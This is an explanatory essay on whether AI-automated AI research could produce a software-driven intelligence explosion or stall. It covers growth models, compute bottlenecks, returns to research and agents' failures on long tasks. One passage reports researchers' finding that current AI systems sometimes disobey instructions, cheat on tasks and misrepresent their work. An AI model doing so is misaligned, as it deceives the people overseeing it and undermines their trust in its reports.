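# Could a software-driven intelligence explosion stall? Long tasks, debugging and research taste in current AI systems

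## What is a software-driven intelligence explosion, and what would make it stall?

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do that work better and faster, and AI progress keeps speeding up without additional computer chips. Software here means nearly everything about an AI system except the hardware: the model's design, the methods and data used to train it, and the tools around it. AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones, and researchers disagree about whether this feedback loop could become self-sustaining.

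One argument that a software-driven intelligence explosion will stall is that current AI systems lose track of what they are doing in long tasks, often fail to find out why an experiment went wrong, and judge poorly which research is worth doing. Human researchers would therefore still be needed, and would set the pace of progress. These systems are language models, which developers train first to predict text word by word and then to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

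### From Good's machine to a fixed stock of chips

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

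He got the date wrong, and his argument starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. It therefore doesn't cover the difficulty people focus on today, which is a system that writes excellent code but picks pointless experiments.

Early mathematical versions of the idea relied on faster hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), describes a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the job of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Such a model can fit a period of very fast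 growth and then break down, for instance because some step in the cycle cannot get any shorter. Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about growth rates, namely how much a system gains by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from an AI system that can do all of AI research while the hardware stays the same. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had long argued that better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but better software can get more work out of the same chips. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models, both in training and in running them, was doubling about every six months with human researchers doing the work. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling in running efficiency means twice as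 many automated researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent statement from those who take the idea seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both researchers who wrote the Forethought study. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They argue that software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once.

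The prospect impresses them because they estimate that an automated workforce would be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. However, the calculation assumes that each automated researcher has the research ability of a top human expert and costs no more to run than a present-day model. Those who argue that progress would stall dispute that such ability is near.

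Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research effort, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that inherently take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The argument for a stall mainly concerns the tasks that are hard to automate. They acknowledge that empirical data are lacking both on which tasks will stay hard and on how strongly those tasks would hold back the others.

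### One research project, from question to next step

Following one project can show where an automated researcher might fail. Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if trained on easy problems before hard ones.

- **Choose a question.** Many other ideas compete for the same chips. The computing power available for trials, as distinct from the final training run, is the team's experiment compute, and it is scarce.
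- **Design an experiment.** The team decides to train two small models that differ only in the order of their problems. It has to pick a size at which the result will still mean something for a model a thousand times larger.
- **Write the code.** Someone writes a program that sorts the problems by difficulty and feeds them to the model.
- **Run it.** The two models train for several days.
- **Find what went wrong.** The model with the sorted problems does worse. Perhaps the idea is bad. Or perhaps the sorting program silently dropped the hardest problems, in which case the run finished without an error message and produced a misleading number.
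- **Interpret the result.** With the fault repaired, the sorted model comes out slightly ahead. That could be chance, or an effect that disappears at larger scale.
- **Decide what to do next.** The team can repeat the trial, pay for a bigger one, or drop the idea.

Research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments, interpreting results and knowing when to give up, matters most at the beginning and end of this list, while debugging comes in the middle. A system that is weak at long tasks has trouble completing the whole sequence, even if it can do each step. AI has progressed furthest in writing code. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (cited by Chan and colleagues).

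This unevenness comes partly from reinforcement learning, a training method that has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. The method requires a score for each attempt. Code is easy to score because a computer can test it within seconds. The choice of which experiment to run is harder to score, because the results may arrive months later, mixed up with the effects of many other decisions.

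### Uplift, acceleration and scores

Two quantities are easy to confuse in this debate: uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI help than without it, and acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. An engineer who writes three times as much code with AI help has a large uplift, but if a shortage of chips was holding the team back, capabilities may improve no faster than before. Acceleration can also come from more money, chips or staff.

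Researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A capabilities index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes one (the ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own (the AECI). Noah Smith pointed out in his newsletter Noahpinion in November 2026 that a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR relies on the AECI and on unpublished data, so readers have to guess how much of the report to believe.

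The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in April 2025 that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for new training data that look practically identical to the test. When a score rises sharply within a year, part of the rise therefore reflects the companies' choice to train for that benchmark.

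### The stall argument

Lambert's essay is also the best-known statement of the skeptics' case. It responds to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents develop into research agents and AI progress accelerates from twice to a hundred times its normal speed. The version of the stall argument that fits current systems has four premises, each of which leaves a question open.

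1. An explosion needs AI to take over nearly all the stages of research. How far can one task that AI does badly hold back everything else?
2. Current systems are weak at long tasks, debugging and research taste. How long can they work without help, can they find the fault in a failed experiment, and can they tell a promising idea from a dull one?
3. Developers will not remove these weaknesses soon. What causes them, and does more training cure them?
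4. Human effort and extra agents cannot make up for them. How much does a research team gain from its hundredth agent?

If all four hold, the loop does not take off, at least for now. The word "soon" limits the conclusion to the near term. People can therefore accept the argument whether they expect systems to acquire research taste in ten years or think the present kind of training will never produce it, though they would disagree about almost everything that follows.

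Lambert based his view that AI must take over nearly everything on the nature of the work. Machine-learning research, he wrote in Interconnects, depends on poking around in data, building intuitions and launching large training runs on a hunch. He gave the example of his own team's work on a model called Tülu 3, in which a small set of synthetic instruction-following data turned out to improve mathematics and reasoning as well. He called it a lucky find, and no score that an agent could have optimised would have led to it.

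Both sides agree that current AI systems have weaknesses. Chan and colleagues write that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the weaknesses will last. Lambert expected reinforcement learning to keep producing gains where checking is simple, as in search and code, but he doubted that better coding would bring scientific judgement with it. In the comments at Interconnects, a reader who thinks an explosion likely suggested training a model to forecast the results of training runs, or rewarding it when its idea improves a small model, in the hope that the skill carries over. Lambert replied that the current gains do not translate into scientific reasoning and intuition. The podcaster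 Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, sides with the reader. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because the answers can be checked and a system can be given thousands of rounds of practice, and that such practice took AI past the best people in mathematics within a few years.

That last point has become stronger since Lambert wrote. His essay relied on the question of why models that had absorbed so much human knowledge had made no discoveries. Patel says AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Lambert's claim that measured capabilities were improving without accelerating also looks weaker now. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI systems can complete at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Neither development settles whether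 AI can judge which research is worth doing. In the mathematics example, people had already chosen the problem, and a proof can be checked.

Lambert and his critic also disagreed about what limits the speed of research. The critic thought that fully automated engineering would make software progress three to five times faster. Lambert answered that multiplying the speed of research depends on computing power, not ability. If he is right, even a system with excellent taste would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, and fixing the weaknesses of current systems would help less than either side supposes.

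In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert argued that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people get more out of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expected AI systems to hit the same limit when they direct the agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent mostly repeats what others have tried. Lambert reasoned from experience and gave no measurements.

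### Never starting, fading, running on

A software-driven intelligence explosion could stall in two ways. The feedback loop never starts if AI speeds up coding but people still do the slow stages of research. Each new model then speeds up research somewhat, but the gains don't compound. The loop starts and then fades if AI takes over the research but the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the automated workforce. If the workforce grows fast enough to overcome that difficulty, progress keeps accelerating.

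Once AI does all the research, whether the explosion fades or continues depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *r* = 2, doubling research input makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers and the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* = ½, the same doubling raises efficiency by only about 40%, and the next one takes longer. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

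The AI weaknesses cited in the stall argument mostly affect whether the loop starts, while diminishing returns determine whether it fades. This distinction helps in reading Lambert, whose position has changed. In 2025 he expected people and AI to work together, with no autonomous take-off for at least a few years. By March 2026 he accepted in Interconnects that models were already improving themselves and had become central to building new ones. He wrote that a true explosion needs a closed loop that produces larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He expected friction to break these conditions and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

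Even a loop that sustains itself will eventually reach a limit. Ord sketches one plausible course in which growth speeds up while automation shortens each cycle, settles at a fast but steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and then levels off at some ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of what any intelligence can do, or of what neural networks can do on the available chips. It might also be much lower, and one possibility Ord lists is that growth stops early because of limitations in the AI that started it. A chip shortage or a deliberate pause would be different, because it wouldn't show whether the loop could have kept going.

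Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably getting close. In a guest post for Noahpinion the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that no explosion is imminent, partly because AI still automates only short pieces of the research process.

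## How far can one task that AI does badly hold back the whole loop?

If one part of a job speeds up and the rest doesn't, the slow part limits the gain. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines with many processors, gives the size of that limit. When a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

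Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do the work that fills 70 of those days. If AI works ten times faster than people, those 70 days shrink to 7 and the other 30 don't change, so the project takes 37 days and is 2.7 times as fast as before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, which is 3.3 times as fast. After the first tenfold speedup, further improvement in what AI already does well can save at most 7 days, while halving the time spent on the remaining work would save 15.

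AI has to take over at least 90% of the work to make research ten times faster, and at least 99% to make it a hundred times faster. If finding the faults in failed experiments takes a tenth of the time, a system that could do everything else would speed research up at most tenfold. This is the arithmetic behind the claim that an explosion needs AI to take over nearly every stage of research.

Something like this has already happened in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30%. The main bottleneck had apparently moved from writing code to the other work that a release requires. By Amdahl's law, these figures would fit a process in which coding was originally a little over a third of the work and became 2.8 times as fast. That share is a rough estimate, since 180% is the top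 of the range.

The slow part can also be an input in short supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible bottlenecks: human labour (if AI systems lack research taste, for example), compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training, and data. The paper treats the feedback loop as a chain that runs from better software to more capable AI and back. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so halving the strength of one link halves the strength of the loop. The paper's rough calibration puts the loop below self-sustaining strength at present.

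Amdahl's law treats the list of tasks as fixed, which is a strong assumption for research. A team short of chips can spend longer designing experiments and run fewer trials. AI also keeps learning new tasks, so the share *a* grows. How long a task that AI does badly can hold back the loop depends on how strong these two effects are.

### Replacing compute with thought

Economists use the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") to describe how easily one input can replace another. For AI research it can be written as

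*Y* = [*wK*^ρ + (1 − *w*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems put into research. The weight *w* is the importance of compute relative to labour. The lower ρ is, the less well labour can replace compute.

In this example, *K* and *L* both equal 1 today and have equal weight, and labour grows while compute stays the same. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2⁵, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast as now, however many capable AI researchers were added. If ρ = 0, the formula becomes √(*KL*) and there is no ceiling, but a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the pace. If ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up.

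With equal weights and fixed compute, research speeds up by these factors:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

The three lower rows differ little with ten times the labour. The choice of ρ matters a great deal once the automated workforce is thousands of times larger than the human one, as it would be in an explosion.

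Epoch AI used this model to argue that compute would stop a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the top speed between 2 and 100 times the present pace. He gave several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research.

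One reason is that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Another is that estimates over longer periods come out closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because a firm that suddenly has plenty of workers can't use them well until it has redesigned its production, which takes years. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could redesign their own work in days or weeks. Manufacturing data also measure what a firm gains from more workers, but not from cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

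These are good reasons to distrust a value of −0.4, but they don't establish a different one. Davidson prefers a range between −0.2 and 0, largely because of his view of the top speed, which is how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress. He finds a speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than 30-fold doubtful, because these researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system. Someone who thinks experiments are the real limit has little reason to share this intuition, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue that the top speed is low.

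Davidson also argues that compute would not matter much in the early stages even if ρ were −0.2. The formula only partly supports him. With a thousand times the labour, which he counts as early, research goes about 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0. Ten times is still dramatic, but it is only about a third of the speed-up at ρ = 0. He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as better software alone being worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

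### What counts as an experiment?

Davidson's most important argument is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion, so the argument for a ceiling, which assumes that one of them stays fixed, would no longer work.

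A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are near-frontier ones, close in size to the largest training runs. Each company builds bigger models as its software improves, so it can't run more of these experiments than before. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller trials. He also points out that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

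The historical argument counts against near-frontier experiments strictly limiting progress. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because companies were also hiring fast in those years and the extra staff could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Extrapolating from smaller experiments also has some support. Forethought's study of automated AI research notes that, before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, it is easier to predict how a known method will behave at a larger scale than whether a new idea will still work there.

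In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for employees, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the size of this response. If σ is above 1, the inputs readily replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

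Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured research compute. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily substitute for compute and that there is no ceiling. When they counted near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

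The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries because models grew so quickly. As compute became cheaper, companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. But they also spent a growing share of their money on compute even as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

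Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong.

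Interviews suggest a milder bottleneck. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports that AI researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If research needed a fixed amount of compute per unit of progress, the slowdown would have been 90%. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and in an intelligence explosion compute per researcher could fall a thousandfold.

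### When the loop feeds itself

A bottleneck can slow research and still leave the loop strong enough to accelerate, because better software also increases the supply of AI labour. The usual starting point is an equation from Charles Jones's work on economic growth. If *A* is the level of software and *L* is the labour that goes into research, software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *L*^λ

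(leaving out a constant). The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in step with software efficiency, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

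d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β+λ)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, and the loop sustains itself only when it exceeds 1. When software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is also the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, and this lets researchers estimate it from historical data.

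Ord makes the same substitution and points out that the resulting model describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

In their Forethought study of automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling efficiency requires two papers, which takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that requires 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long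 as the one before, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

A loop with *r* below 1 slows down but could still be disruptive. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson estimate that the software would then be about 30 times better in just under a year.

Eth and Davidson used data on fields such as image recognition and computer chess to estimate that *r* lies between about 1 and 4. They lowered the range to 0.5–2 for a scenario in which the stock of chips stops growing, because some past software progress may have come from extra hardware, which allowed more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale also gave researchers new easy improvements to find, since nobody had yet looked for methods that only work at that scale.

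The follow-up study from Forethought, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds this discount to the equation. It assumes ρ = 0 and gives labour a weight of one half, so doubling labour raises research input by only about 40%, and the effective *r* becomes half of λ/β. With the study's central values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, compute limits cut *r* from 2.4 to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 through a series of adjustments. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.

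- **2.8:** More efficient training also yields more capable models, which they valued at a further doubling.
- **4:** Improvements made after the main training run add to the gains.
- **3:** Experiment compute would stop growing.
- **1.7:** A fixed stock of hardware would offer no new scales to explore.
- **1.2:** Returns would worsen as the easiest improvements ran out before 2030.

They estimated that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6. The adjustment for more capable models is based on toy experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the estimate would be about 0.6. So whether *r* clears the threshold depends on how much more a smarter AI researcher contributes than an extra copy of the old one, which is hard to measure.

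If ρ is below zero, compute holds research back more as the workforce grows. At ρ = −0.2, labour starts with a weight of one half, which falls below 30% once the workforce is a hundred times as large. An effective *r* that started at 1.2 would by then have dropped to about 0.7. Research would be going six times as fast as when the loop began, but each doubling of software would take longer than the last.

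The result changes if better software also lets useful experiments run on less compute. Compute and labour then grow together, and the full λ/β applies. The dispute over compute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, and also on how well AI systems choose experiments, since good choices get more out of the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, an explosion only needs *r* to exceed 1 if labour can easily replace compute. Otherwise it needs β to be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

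Time is a bottleneck that more efficient software can only partly remove, because AI researchers don't become smarter until the next model finishes training. Forethought suggests that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Eth and Davidson concluded that the need for retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, as Ord expects, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time the way it does in the equation.

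### Cheaper AI labour and new abilities

The condition *r* > 1 assumes that AI can already do all the research, so it can't show how much a task that AI does badly would matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption and models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

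If AI labour were free and unlimited, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, so total research could not exceed what people could do alone multiplied by

1 / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1−σ))

where *a* is now the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is zero, this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, 3.3 times when AI can do 70% of the work. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling for the same 70% is about 22 times. At 90% it is 10 times with no substitution and more than 360 times with his value.

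Cheaper AI labour moves research closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. If AI got cheaper but learned no new tasks, the human tasks would take up more and more of the effort, and progress would slow as improvements became harder to find. New capabilities raise the ceiling by shrinking the set of tasks that only people can do, but they don't enlarge the automated workforce, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs AI to get cheaper and to learn new tasks, both fast enough, and faster progress on one can't make up for too little on the other.

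Tadepalli's model weakens the claim that AI must take over nearly everything before an explosion can start. In the model, people always keep some tasks, but the loop can still sustain itself if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough as AI learns more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated a version of *r* for each condition. He got 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research staff. He got 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. On that central estimate for capability, each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of human-only tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling elevenfold. He then drew random values for each input to reflect its uncertainty, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He cautions that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the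 weaker condition in 80% of the draws, so in his model an explosion is more likely to fail because AI labour doesn't get cheaper fast enough than because AI can't learn the remaining tasks.

That finding runs against the argument that tasks AI does badly will cause a stall. But it depends on how Tadepalli measured capability. No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so he used time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. He combined the trend in horizons with the spread of task lengths in the 96 tasks that METR uses to measure horizons. On these data, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

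The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If choosing the next experiment takes a person an hour, the model counts that choice as automated as soon as AI can handle hour-long tasks, even if AI still chooses badly. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Suppose instead that AI can never do 5% of the work, however short or long the tasks are. In Tadepalli's model, the loop must then eventually fade, because the ceiling stops rising while improvements keep getting harder to find. If no task can make up for another, the ceiling is 20 times what people could do alone. At his central value for σ, it is about 2,000 times, so progress could still accelerate enormously before the missing 5% stops the acceleration.

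## Why might AI systems lose their way in long tasks?

An agent that trains two small models and compares them may take several hundred steps. It opens files, edits code, starts a run, reads the output and decides what to do next, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to get the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete at a success rate *s*:

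*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

People have used this arithmetic to argue that language models will never manage long tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, using similar assumptions, called such models "doomed" in a 2023 slide deck. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that, by the same arithmetic, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer, even though it adds less than one point to a test score. Progress can therefore look slow on short questions while the length of task a model can handle is growing fast.

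The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes them. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and it completes 693 steps instead of 69. If its accuracy falls as the task goes on, it completes fewer steps than the table shows.

Mistakes may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent is 99.9% accurate per step on half its tasks and 98.1% accurate on the other half, which averages 99%. If every task has 693 steps, it completes about half of the first group and almost none of the second, or about a quarter overall. The formula with *p* = 99% would predict about one in a thousand.

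Agents must find their mistakes before they can repair them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that current models could not locate the first mistake, as marked by people, in records of runs 20 to 200 steps long. Most of the mistakes that led to failure were in reasoning and planning, and such mistakes often produce no error message. Agents do better when a crash or a failed test reveals the mistake. In the transcripts that METR researchers read for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), newer models adapted to mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out relevant information.

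### A half-life for AI agents

It is hard to say what counts as one step in a real project. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by using the time that a skilled person would need for the task. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which gives

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by *T*₅₀, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

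In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's data were close to this, though the horizon shrank somewhat faster as the required success rate rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord looked at, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across the models in METR's study, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

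People's success rates declined more slowly on longer tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

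He has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, *k*, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model predicts a 6% chance of success on a 40-hour task, while the revised model, with *k* at 0.6, predicts 20%. But the revised model predicts less success on short tasks. It lowers the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to about an hour and a half, and the 99% horizon from nearly nine minutes to half a minute. Ord warns against trusting the last figure, since the curve that METR uses fits the data slightly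 better and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the falling failure rate in METR's curves can't support the conclusion that agents get more reliable once they have settled into a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant, because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

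Zhao's remedy is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. In the older of METR's two data releases, both runs succeeded more often than this for all five frontier models, which suggests the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's test also relies on assumptions that researchers can't check with these data, and the time a person needs may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

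### When the plan is already given

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task was so simple, with both the words to look up and their values supplied, that failures had to come from carrying out the plan.

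All but the smallest models got the first sum right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the record caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because language models learn to predict text, a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong one more likely.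 The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lost almost no accuracy with a long correct record but still did worse when it contained errors.

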